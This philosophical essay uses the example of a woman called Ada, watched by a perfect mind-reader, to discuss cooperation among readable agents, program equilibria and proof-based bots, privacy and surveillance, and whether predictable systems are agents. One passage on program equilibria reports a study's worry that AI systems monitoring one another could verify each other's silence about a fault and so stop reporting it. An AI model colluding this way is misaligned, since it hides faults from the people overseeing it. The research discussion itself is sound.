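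If the driver could not read faces, an honest promise would look the same as a dishonest one, and a driver unwilling to carry liars might leave both people behind. So Ada is better off being readable, provided she would keep her word.

David Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared people who always do whatever benefits them most with people who cooperate if they expect their partner to cooperate. I will call them exploiters and conditional cooperators.

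Gauthier began with people who can read each other completely. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines the two arguments he set against each other. According to the first, Ada does better as an exploiter however likely other people are to cooperate with her. Gauthier rejected it because, if others can see her character, it affects how likely they are to cooperate. The argument he rejected resembles the case for taking both boxes, since it holds other people's behaviour fixed while Ada's character changes.

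Real people can read each other only partly, so Gauthier also worked out how well they must do it. Suppose people meet in pairs. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 1. Three quantities matter:

- r is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and so the chance that Ada's partner is one.
- p is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate.
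- q is the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes an exploiter for one of her own kind and cooperates with him.

In all other meetings neither person cooperates. The expected payoffs are

conditional cooperator: r[2p/3 + (1 − p)/3] + (1 − r)(1 − q)/3 = 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

exploiter: r[q + (1 − q)/3] + (1 − r)/3 = 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is larger when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, or rp > (1 + r)q. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

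p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If a tenth of the population cooperates conditionally, p must be more than eleven times q. The threshold falls to three times if half do, and to about twice if almost everyone does. Suppose Ada and another cooperator recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, and exploiters fool her 15 per cent of the time. The ratio is four, so conditional cooperation is the better policy once more than a third of the population cooperates conditionally, even though observation is far from perfect on either side.

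The condition shows which kind of person does better. But a causal theorist will say that once Ada has recognised a partner who is about to cooperate, she can still get 1 instead of 2/3 by exploiting him. This is the same dispute as the one about the glass boxes, and Gauthier's algebra does not resolve it.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be completely readable to each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

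The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Gauthier's meetings. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect, meaning they don't cooperate. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

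It is fragile, since a single extra space in the code would make the programs defect. It would be better for each program to look at what the other does, but if each ran the other to find out, they might never finish. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs instead. The main one is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only truths, no program can exploit DupocBot.

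When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Despite this circularity, both cooperate. Let X be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy."

1. From DupocBot's code, the proof system can prove that if X has a proof of at most k symbols, then X is true.
2. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself.
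3. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, if k is large enough, X has a proof short enough for DupocBot to find.
4. Each program finds the proof and cooperates, so each player gets 3.

X is true only because the programs prove it. In this way it resembles the self-fulfilling beliefs in Velleman's theory, but DupocBot does not have to accept X before proving it.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled, for their proof system, the outcome of a match that earlier researchers had left open. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When they meet, DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the names of the actions turns a proof of either statement into an equally long proof of the other, so both searches succeed or both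 fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, DupocBot's player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program had the other's complete code, but neither could prove within its limit what the other would do.

In practice, agents usually know less about each other than these programs do. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program only probabilities about which program it is facing. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect, so being readable helps only if what others can see constrains what a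 program will do. For instance, a program that is observed only on a few test cases can cooperate on those and defect on the rest.

In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain, and it also increased cooperation in a model where more successful programs become more common. They see this as only partly good news, because they are interested in AI systems that check one another. If two such systems can each verify that the other will keep quiet about a fault, the one that would have reported it may no longer have a reason to.

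## Being watched and governing oneself, from 1971

Suppose now that the reader only follows Ada's thoughts all afternoon, making no forecast, filling no boxes and having no wish to influence her. It sees her settle on A for a few minutes, go back to B, and rehearse what she will tell A's manager, doing his voice as well as her own. It also notices that she would enjoy working at B partly because B once rejected her brother. At five she takes B, as she would have done unobserved. Does she have anything to complain about?

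The philosopher Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that people in her position do. His paper, *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (reprinted in 1984), begins by distinguishing two senses of "private". What a couple do in the bushes is private in the first sense only if nobody sees them. A person's affairs are private in the second sense if other people ought not to pry into them without her consent. They are still private when somebody pries, which is why she can complain. Ada's afternoon is now private only in the second sense.

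Benn based the complaint on respect for persons. He thought that seeing someone as a person means seeing her as a chooser who acts on her own understanding of her situation. Someone who watches her openly changes that situation in a way she can take into account, but a hidden watcher also conceals the change from her. Ada does the manager's voice because she thinks she is alone, and the reader has deliberately made that belief false for reasons that are not Ada's.

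This explains why secrecy is part of the offence rather than something that makes watching harmless. But the argument applies most clearly to things people would do differently in front of an audience, and taking B is probably not one of them. Nor does Ada decide to have most of her thoughts on the assumption that nobody can see them. She does have some control over whether she dwells on the petty thought about her brother, and she might have dropped it if she had known about the reader. So Benn identifies a way the reader fails to respect Ada's self-government, but it is less clear that she governed her choice of job any less.

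Mayes, in *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, denies that watching someone violates her privacy if she never notices and nothing comes of it. He and Mark Alfino define the right to privacy as the right to exercise one's practical rationality, which includes learning, deliberating and deciding, without undue interference. Gathering information about Ada does not interfere with these activities unless she becomes aware of it or someone uses the information to limit what she does. Mayes imagines a "benign voyeur" that knows everything about you but can neither harm you nor tell anyone who might. He thinks no rational person who understood what it was could be disturbed by it for long. He accepts, with some amusement, that a voyeur's main duty is then to avoid detection.

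The example does not quite test Benn's argument, because a person who understands what the voyeur is knows that it exists, so it is not deceiving her about her situation. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* has a better test, in which a stranger in a remote country looks at secretly taken nude photographs of a woman before they are destroyed. If she finds out, her distress is real, and Benn's argument gives it a rational basis that it may otherwise seem to lack. She has learned that someone deliberately hid her own circumstances from her.

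In *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Calo (2011) sorts harms much as Mayes does, into the unwanted perception of being observed and the use of information against a person. But Calo holds that someone can violate a person's privacy without causing a privacy harm. So the reader may have wronged Ada even if it has harmed her in neither way.

### Whether God should look away

People who believe in an omniscient God think he sees all their thoughts, and some philosophers have asked whether he should. Lackey (1984), in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy*, argued that the right to privacy derives from a right to moral autonomy, which people have even against God. On this view, God either continues to know everything and violates that right without justification, or restricts his knowledge out of respect for it and cannot be the perfect and final judge of all things.

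Margaret Falls-Corbitt and F. Michael McLain argued in 1992 that God restricts his knowledge. On their view, respecting a person's autonomy means letting her choices largely determine what happens to her. So if she does not want someone to know something about her, that person has a duty not to find out, though other duties can outweigh it. They thought the same was true of God, because he gave people free will so that they could develop good characters and close relationships, and both require some privacy, even from him.

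Davison (1997), in *Privacy and Control*, replies that God could not look away. Traditional theists believe that he sustains everything in existence from moment to moment, so he is present wherever anything happens. If he cannot avoid knowing, he has no duty to avoid it. Davison adds that people differ in what they regard as private, and that these differences are revealing, so it seems God could not find out which facts to avoid without learning something private. A reader that wanted to spare Ada would have a similar difficulty, although it could ask her before it looked, or not look at all.

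Davison also denies that privacy is control over information. Suppose he leaves his briefcase at your house, you ask him over the telephone what is in it, and he freely tells you. If he had refused, you would have opened it. He could not have kept the contents from you, but you have not violated his privacy. (Davison acknowledges that the example has the same structure as Frankfurt's story about Black.) He therefore defines a violation, roughly, as deliberately finding out something private about someone without her consent. On this definition the silent reader violates Ada's privacy even if she never learns of it.

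Falls-Corbitt and McLain also worried about what being fully known would do to a person, because friends become close partly by choosing what to tell each other, and nobody can tell God anything new. Davison answers that parents who know what a child did often ask anyway, so that the child can own up, and that the child can do so even knowing that they know. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that God ordinarily knows people as he knows cabbages and nebulae, but that someone who willingly accepts being known treats herself as a person before him. This contrast resembles Strawson's between people and things to be managed. Ada could open herself to a reader in this way, but only to one she knew about. Confession is an unusually favourable example, though, because owning up still matters when the listener knows the facts, whereas telling a friend your news depends on her not having heard it.

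Davison is less convincing about trust. Falls-Corbitt and McLain argued that a person whose every thought God observes can never learn that God trusts her or that she deserves that trust. Davison answers that trusting someone requires giving up control over what he does, but doesn't require being ignorant of what he will do. He says he could trust his five-year-old nephew to leave some candy alone even if he knew the boy would eat it. That sounds more like testing the boy than trusting him. Still, the boy can learn something about himself when left alone with the candy, whatever his uncle knows, and Ada can do the same if her reader doesn't interfere.

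The most serious worry concerns independent thought. To think a moral question through, people must sometimes consider whether a repugnant idea is true, and Falls-Corbitt and McLain thought this would be easier if God listened only when asked. Davison replies that people can clearly do this in front of an omniscient God, since some who believed in one have adopted such ideas. He thinks it doesn't matter that privacy would make this easier, unless it is extremely difficult without privacy. But if self-government comes in degrees, smaller difficulties matter too. If the thought of being watched makes Ada abandon half the lines of reasoning that embarrass her, she can still think for herself, but she does so less.

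Falls-Corbitt and McLain also feared that a person who always felt observed would experience her private thoughts as performances, and would feel less responsible for them because they were no longer uniquely hers. Davison thinks that knowing God sees his thoughts would instead make him feel more responsible for them, perhaps even too responsible. He also thinks that a thought does not become someone else's because someone else knows about it. That seems right, since the reader that sees Ada's grudge against B does not share it. But an actor's performance is also her own, so this does not answer the worry that Ada would start thinking for an audience.

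### Whether there is a right against being read

Lackey started from a right to privacy and concluded that an omniscient God would be at fault. Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argue instead that people have no such right. If they did, an omniscient being would violate it as thoroughly as anyone could. Yet believers think that God is both omniscient and morally perfect, and do not accuse him of violating any right.

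Persson and Savulescu argue that rights concern what people do, whereas acquiring information happens to a person. If your eyes are open, you cannot help learning what is in front of you, just as you may not be able to help feeling afraid. Other people can have a right that you not use certain means of finding things out, or that you not blackmail them with what you learn, but they cannot have a right that you not come to know it. Persson and Savulescu imagine mind-readers who learn everything about us from a passing glance into our eyes. Such a glance would affect our bodies no more than an ordinary look does, so they think it would not violate our rights to our bodies or property either.

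They accept, however, that it may be wrong to keep staring at someone lying naked and helpless in the street, because staring is an action. The same reasoning could apply to Ada's reader. It may learn a good deal at a glance without doing anything wrong, but following her thoughts for five hours seems to be an action. So even if Persson and Savulescu are right about information, the reader may still have to justify how it gets that information.

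Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, objects that describing an omniscient and perfect being is not enough to refute a right, because one can describe a being that conflicts with any right. The argument therefore requires that God exist, or at least be possible, and Lundgren thinks it fails even then. If God cannot help knowing everything, he does no wrong by knowing it. If he can limit what he knows, a good God would do so whenever knowing would violate someone's right. At most, the argument shows that other considerations can override the right to privacy, which hardly anyone denies.

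In an earlier paper, *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, Elliott and Soifer (2017) offered both an excuse and a justification for God's infringement of people's privacy, and argued that the same defence can apply to human governments. An excuse shows that someone is not to blame for an act, while a justification shows that the act was right or at least permitted. A reader that can turn its attention elsewhere does not have the excuse that it could not help seeing. It therefore needs a justification, such as preventing a serious crime, and Ada's choice between two honest jobs does not provide one.

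Some people think no justification should be enough for reading someone's mind. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* quotes Paul Root Wolpe, who wants to treat the skull as "a domain of absolute privacy". The same paper notes that human rights law allows governments to limit privacy for good reasons but makes no exceptions to freedom of thought. It is debatable which of these a reader threatens. If people who know about the reader stop pursuing certain thoughts, the reader seems to restrict their freedom of thought. If they don't know about it, their thinking doesn't change, so the case against the reader rests on privacy.

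In 2025, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued that if AI systems might have interests that matter morally, there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from these systems and treating the systems well. Some safety measures, including surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans. Developers could argue, as Ada's reader cannot, that without inspection they might be unable to tell whether a system is dangerous, but that would not justify every use of what they find.

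### What she shows other people

When Ada's manager asks, she says that she enjoyed meeting his team. She found them dull, and he suspects as much. Thomas Nagel thought that this kind of restraint is very different from dishonesty, because everyone knows the conventions. *Concealment And Exposure*, Metapsychology's review of his book, explains that he thought such conventions separate what calls for a response from what others may ignore, which lets people get on with each other and still have "a relatively free inner life".

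If the manager could see exactly how bored Ada had been, he would have to respond, even if only by pretending not to have noticed. The silent reader never responds, so Nagel's account gives Ada a reason to keep her thoughts from people she has to deal with, but it does not show that a reader she never hears from makes her inner life less free.

David Velleman connected concealment more closely with agency. In his interpretation of Genesis, Adam and Eve gained private selves when they discovered that they could choose against their inclinations. Their nakedness then shamed them because their bodies might still obey instinct instead of their will. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Shame on Us*, he thought everyone also creates a public persona, distinct from the private self and necessary for any social interaction. Berkovski, in *Two Notions of Shame*, considers two interpretations of this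 theory and finds neither a credible alternative to the usual view that shame is mainly an injury to self-esteem. If the usual view is right, Ada's shame at being read might show only that she thinks less of herself.

Even if Velleman is right about shame, the reader has not taken away Ada's agency. She can still feel like telling the manager that his team is dull, and choose to be polite. The reader sees both the impulse and the choice, so it sees her use the ability that Velleman thinks gave Adam and Eve private selves. But she cannot present herself to the reader as someone who never had the impulse. She has lost some control over her relationship with the reader, but not the one with the manager, as long as the reader tells him nothing.

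She would lose much more if everyone she met could read her, because she could no longer show one side of herself to her friends and another to her employer. Gauthier's cooperators benefited from being readable, but they needed others to see only whether they would cooperate, and could have kept feelings such as boredom private.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In 2002 Onora O'Neill argued that demands for openness can encourage deception. For example, a head teacher who expects the public to read her references may write bland ones. Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks openness can do more harm than this, because people may stop acting on their real reasons. Experts often cannot explain their reasons to outsiders. If they have to publicly justify everything they do, they may do only what outsiders can understand.

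For years Charity Navigator, an organisation that rates charities, based its ratings mainly on the share of donations that reached the people they were meant to help. Beyond a certain point, a charity that cuts its internal spending cannot hire the right specialists, but the ratings put pressure on charities to cut it anyway. Nguyen met a similar problem when he had to report on his philosophy department's results. He and his colleagues cared about making students more curious and intellectually humble, while legislators often wanted graduation rates and incomes.

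Suppose Ada has worked in her field for fifteen years and senses, without being able to say why, that A's team is about to fall apart. If she had to defend her choice to her parents, she might talk about the salaries instead. O'Neill worries that she would be hiding her real reason, while Nguyen worries that she might start choosing by salary.

A perfect reader would not put Ada under this pressure in the same way. It doesn't need an explanation, because it can see her judgement and the experience behind it. If it is also capable enough to tell whether her judgement is sound, she doesn't need to replace that judgement with a simpler one. Nguyen allows for this when he says that openness would be fine if the outside world were "a perfectly good judge". But Ada must believe that the reader is capable, or she may still choose whatever is easiest to defend. She would also face the original pressure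 again if the reader reported her reasons to her parents.

Nguyen's other argument is about reasons that are intimate to a community and hard to explain to people without its background. He describes a university LGBTQ+ support group that had to justify its budget to administrators, most of whom were not LGBTQ+. The group wanted money for a centre where its members could feel safe, which the administrators saw as discriminatory.

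If the administrators' only problem was ignorance, a more capable reader would not share it. It could see what the centre meant to each student and what their lives were like without it. But it might still not think the centre worth paying for, because perfect observation guarantees only that it understands why the students value the centre, not that it values the centre too. So the argument from intimate reasons still applies if the reader has different values and the students have something to lose by its verdict. They would then be tempted to replace their own reasons with ones it respects. The same could happen to experts whose standards the reader understands but does not accept, so the remaining worry is about the reader's values, whether the reasons come from expertise or from belonging to a community.

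### Known, suspected and undetected

Suppose the reader introduces itself to Ada at noon. Benn's complaint about hidden watching no longer applies, because she knows she is being watched, but Davison's may still apply, because she has not consented. Falls-Corbitt and McLain's worry about thinking for an audience now applies, and so does Nguyen's argument if Ada doubts the reader's ability or values. She could avoid a camera by going into another room to think, but she can't avoid the reader that way.

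Many religious believers have thought that God saw their every thought, and they have still deliberated, changed their minds and done things they believed he would condemn. This is good evidence that people can know about a perfect reader and remain agents. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, since we do not know which thoughts they might have pursued if they had felt alone.

Now suppose that Ada only suspects there is a reader, and that it works for her present employer. Thinking frankly about how badly the employer treats her would improve her decision by an amount worth 1 to her, but if the employer found out, it would cost her 50. If p is her credence that the employer would find out, she does better to avoid the subject when

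50p > 1,

which means when p is more than 0.02. A suspicion of slightly over 2 per cent is enough. She may not be able to stop the thought from occurring to her, but she can refuse to follow it up, and she then chooses between A and B without having properly considered why she wants to leave.

This can happen even if there is no reader, in which case her suspicion has restricted her thinking for nothing. If there is a reader and she has dismissed the idea, Benn's complaint applies, because the reader has kept her mistaken about her circumstances. Mayes mentions the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example of surveillance that seriously undermines practical rationality. People in the novel never know whether anyone is watching them at a given moment, so they have to behave as if someone always is.

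If Ada does not suspect that the reader is observing her, neither fear of it nor the wish to please it can affect her reasoning. The worry about performance does not apply, and neither does Nguyen's argument, because she cannot adapt her reasons to a judge she has never thought of. Benn's and Davison's arguments, which concern how the reader treats her rather than how well she thinks, still apply. If the reader later uses what it saw to steer her, she can also object to the steering.

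An observer that regrets secretly watching an agent has no easy way to put things right. If it confesses, it stops deceiving her, but she may wonder whether it is watching again the next time she has a decision to make. If it stops watching and says nothing, she can think as freely as before, but she will never know that it watched her, so she can neither object nor forgive it.

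## Whether a perfect reader would still find an agent, from 1981

The reader that spied on Ada all afternoon saw her thinking. She settled on A, remembered how B had treated her brother, and went back to B. Suppose instead that the reader is more like Laplace's intelligence and follows only particles. At noon it correctly calculates every movement Ada's fingers will make at five and every sound she will make on the telephone, without using words such as "want", "believe" or "decide". One might conclude that agents exist only for observers who cannot do the physics.

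### Three ways to predict someone

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of nature and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Most people can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

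The third is the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. To predict Ada this way, her friends work out what she ought to believe, given what she has seen and heard, and what she ought to want. They then predict that she will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity really has beliefs and desires, and that having them involves nothing more. On this view, even a thermostat has a few very simple ones.

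Too many things seem to count as believers by this standard. The lectern in Dennett's lecture room behaves exactly like a rational being that thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up its beliefs to fit, so we learn nothing new by attributing them. With people, attributing beliefs is often the only way to predict what they will do.

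But that may be a fact about our own limits. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see particles on Wall Street where we see brokers and bids, and can use them to predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead. If Ada has beliefs only because her friends cannot predict her in any other way, she has none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable for someone to be a believer to one observer and not to a cleverer one.

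He replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Ada could likewise accept B by telephone or by letter, or ask a friend to tell B. These events have little in common physically, but after any of them B will find her a desk and A will ring the runner-up. The Martians can predict each sequence and still not notice that all of them are ways of accepting B.

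Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how hard the car must brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human made no such calculations.

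Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. A Martian that competes with someone already treats that person as having beliefs and wanting to win. An audience member in Oxford suggested that the Martian could treat its opponent as a mechanism too, and calculate what she would say. Dennett accepted this, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the traffic had produced a true sentence about the car.

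Dennett's Martian need not stay baffled. It could calculate that in different traffic the husband would have braked elsewhere or taken another road, and would still have come home with the wine. It would then have found the pattern Dennett was talking about. Without that calculation, it will keep seeing coincidences that the human does not see.

### Patterns that anyone could find

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) later used compression to explain what makes such a pattern real. A thousand-digit string of "01" repeated five hundred times can be described much more briefly than by writing it out, while a random string usually cannot. We could record everything Ada does at work for ten years, or write down what she wants and believes and list the occasions when she did something we would not expect from them. If the list of exceptions is short, the second record is shorter. *Real patterns,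 the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* develops the idea, arguing that people learn about their surroundings by extracting such patterns from what they sense.

A shorter description of Ada's behaviour exists no matter who is observing her. The Martians don't need it, because they can store and use the long version. But observers can differ in how many exceptions they accept in return for brevity. Two descriptions of Ada might be equally short and fail on different occasions. According to one, she prefers B because she wants harder work. According to the other, she mostly wants to prove something to the firm that rejected her brother, and the harder work is an excuse. Dennett thought that if two such interpretations predicted equally well, there might be no further fact about which was right.

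That concession is real but limited, because both interpretations describe someone who acts on beliefs and desires. They differ on what Ada wants, but in both she wants something. Compression alone also cannot make her an agent, since a planet's orbit has a very short description and nobody thinks the planet is trying to follow it. James McAllister says that scientific data contain many patterns, and that one has to ask which are evidence of something in the world. For agency, the relevant question is whether a thing is better described by its goals than by how it reacts.

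### A calculation with two models

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that question into a calculation. Their observer sees only what goes into a system and what comes out, and compares two kinds of model. A device model states directly how the system responds to each input. An agent model states what the system is trying to achieve and works out what it should do, allowing for some mistakes. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

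P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G and D are the probabilities that the agent model and the device model gave to the behaviour before it happened.

Suppose Ada has chosen between an easier and a harder task ten times and has always taken the harder one. An agent model on which she wants harder work but sometimes slips might give each choice a probability of 0.9, and so all ten a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. If the only rival is a device that tosses a coin, D is 1/1,024 and the probability that she is an agent is about 0.997. But a reader that knows the exact mechanism in her brain has a model that gives the same ten choices a probability of 1. With that model as the rival, the probability that she is an agent falls to 0.349/1.349, or about 0.26.

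This comparison treats a complete theory of Ada's brain as no more extravagant than "she wants harder work". Orseau and colleagues suggest charging for length, so that a device whose description takes ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose that the mechanism takes ℓ bits more to describe than the agent model does. The probability that Ada is an agent is then

0.349 / (0.349 + 2^−ℓ).

It exceeds one half when ℓ is more than about 1.5. With two extra bits it is 0.58, and with ten, the number needed just to list the ten choices, it is 0.997 again. A real description of a brain would take vastly more bits.

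A model's length is counted only once, however, while its errors keep adding up. If Ada departs from the agent model one time in ten, that model needs about 0.47 more bits per choice, on average, than a mechanism that is always right. A mechanism that takes a thousand more bits to describe will therefore have the shorter total after about 2,100 choices. One that takes a trillion more would need over two trillion choices, more than anyone makes in a lifetime. But if the reader also wants to predict how her fingers move, the agent model is of little use and the mechanism has the shorter total much sooner. Which model is better therefore depends on what the reader is trying to predict as well as on what it knows.

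Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device model was more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. In another run it headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one instead. An observer whose agent models allowed changes of goal was almost certain that this was an agent, while one whose models did not would have called it a device. An observer whose models don't allow such changes might make the same mistake about Ada, who settled on A for a few minutes before going back to B.

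Some of the programs that count as devices contain a planner, which takes a goal and works out how to reach it. If running time is ignored, anything that has a short description as an agent therefore has a description as a device that is longer by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues say that penalizing running time as well as length would weaken this result, but a reader that calculates instantly has little reason to do so. The shortest mechanical description of Ada that it finds may then include a goal and a planner that works out how she will pursue it, in which case the reader would have found an agent but classified it as a device.

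The calculation treats the two models as mutually exclusive, but Ada may well be a mechanism that pursues goals, so the figure of 0.26 is not a 26 per cent chance that she wants anything. Orseau and colleagues say that every physical system can be described either way, and that their probability measures how much sense it makes, for a given observer, to call something an agent.

### Whether agency begins where explanation gives out

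The Romans thought gods sent thunder and lightning. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that we stopped seeing lightning as someone's action when we found out how it works. He thinks the same could happen with people. If we could follow everything in a human brain, what it did would look "like an apple falling to the ground". On this view, we call events actions when their causes are too complex or too well hidden for us to follow.

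Biehl also gives a definition of action that does not depend on how clever a particular observer is. He models a universe as a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and an entity as a pattern in the grid, which may move or change shape. Roughly, an entity acts if there is another possible history of the universe that meets two conditions:

- At one moment, an entity occupies the same cells as the first one does, and everything outside those cells is the same in both histories.
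- At the next moment, the two entities are different.

Nobody elsewhere in the universe could have predicted which of the two would happen, because the rest of the universe was the same in both cases.

Under this definition, a record of Ada's state could prevent her from acting. Suppose that her universe is deterministic, and that a reader elsewhere in it keeps a complete record of her state that cannot be wrong. In any history where the rest of the universe is the same, the record is the same, so Ada is in the same state and does the same thing next. By Biehl's definition, she therefore does not act. If the reader erases the record and every trace of it at half past four, she may be able to act again at five. A record outside the universe would make no difference at any time. Biehl calls his definition deliberately weak and leaves goals for a separate account. Even so, it is hard to believe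 that whether Ada acts when she accepts a job could depend on a record nobody consults.

Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a thing can be a candidate for agency even if we can explain it mechanically. In his view, behaviour is an action if it can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a physical explanation, but if you hold your breath to stop the hiccups, you also have reasons, since you find them annoying and have heard that this works. Hooker imagines a household robot whose program he knows so well that he could work out everything it will do. One day it leaves the dishes and explains that its joints are rusty and its mechanic told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that if he can regularly deal with the robot in this way, he can reasonably regard it as an agent, even though he could have predicted everything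 it said.

So on Hooker's account, Ada can be an agent even if the reader predicts everything she does. Some other parts of his account are less convincing. He thinks reasons must be coherent to explain an action, and that unethical reasons are not coherent, so if Ada broke a promise merely because it suited her, she would not be acting at all. He also leaves open whether anyone *must* regard the robot as an agent, arguing only that people who choose to deal with it as one are committed to regarding it as one. A Martian that never speaks to Ada has made no such choice. Yet he also mentions people who refused to see members of other races as moral agents, although the people they rejected plainly acted for reasons. If the refusal was a mistake about the people rejected, it was a mistake whether or not anyone had chosen to talk to them.

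### Whether every answer needs a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It starts from four properties that a system needs to have agency, and argues that we cannot decide whether a system has any of them without first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

| Property | What we must choose first |
|---|---|
| A boundary between it and its surroundings | Where the boundary lies, for instance whether a person's stick is part of her |
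| Being the source of its own actions | Which causes and effects to include in the model |
| Having a goal | What makes a goal meaningful, since a rock might "want" to roll downhill |
| Adapting to what happens | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

They call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

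The third property is perhaps the most important, and we can test the claim on Ada. Her behaviour alone would fit a goal of harder work, or a goal of simply accepting B at five o'clock. It would even fit her valuing every outcome equally, since every choice would then be as good as any other. Observers who could only watch her would need some further principle to choose between these descriptions.

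But a perfect reader also knows what Ada would have done if things had been different. If A had offered the harder work, she would have taken A. The first description predicts this, the second gets it wrong, and the third predicts nothing. Someone could still say that Ada wants easy work and always chooses the job she wants least, which fits the same facts. To reject this, we have to assume that people generally go for what they want, as Dennett's intentional stance requires. So Abel and colleagues are right that we need an assumption. But under that rival description too, Ada has a goal that guides her choice, however perversely.

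Abel and colleagues' argument shows that a question about agency must specify a system and a kind of change, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the observer once these are specified. People on a platform and on a train disagree about whether a suitcase is moving, but they can agree about how fast it is moving relative to the train. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the existence of more than one possible frame doesn't show that it is. Anyone can adopt a frame in which rocks have plans, for example, but that frame doesn't help predict what rocks will do.

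### A measurable condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that on this view agency belongs to the perspective and not to the system. They look inside the system instead, because systems with very different mechanisms can behave alike. Let I be the input at some time, R the response, and T the rule that turns one into the other. Leaving out random noise, they distinguish three classes:

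- In Class I, the response is just the input made larger or smaller, and the system has no memory.
- In Class II, R = T(I). The system may remember past inputs, but the rule T never changes.
- In Class III, the system's own responses change the rule. If G is the way they change it, the next rule is G(T, R).

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a simple thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its history. They fed each a regular wave and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which indicates memory. A memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that gradually drifted, because the way it responded was changing.

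This test doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the system. Kagan and colleagues wrote down the equations of the adaptive memristor and could calculate everything it would do, yet the memristor still belongs to Class III. If the results of Ada's earlier choices change how she weighs job offers, that remains true however much the reader knows.

However, the classes depend on the observer more than they appear to. We can always describe a system's changing rule as part of its state. The adaptive memristor then has a larger state and one fixed rule, so it appears to belong to Class II. To keep it in Class III, we have to decide which variables belong to the state and which to the rule, the kind of choice Abel and colleagues had in mind. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II.

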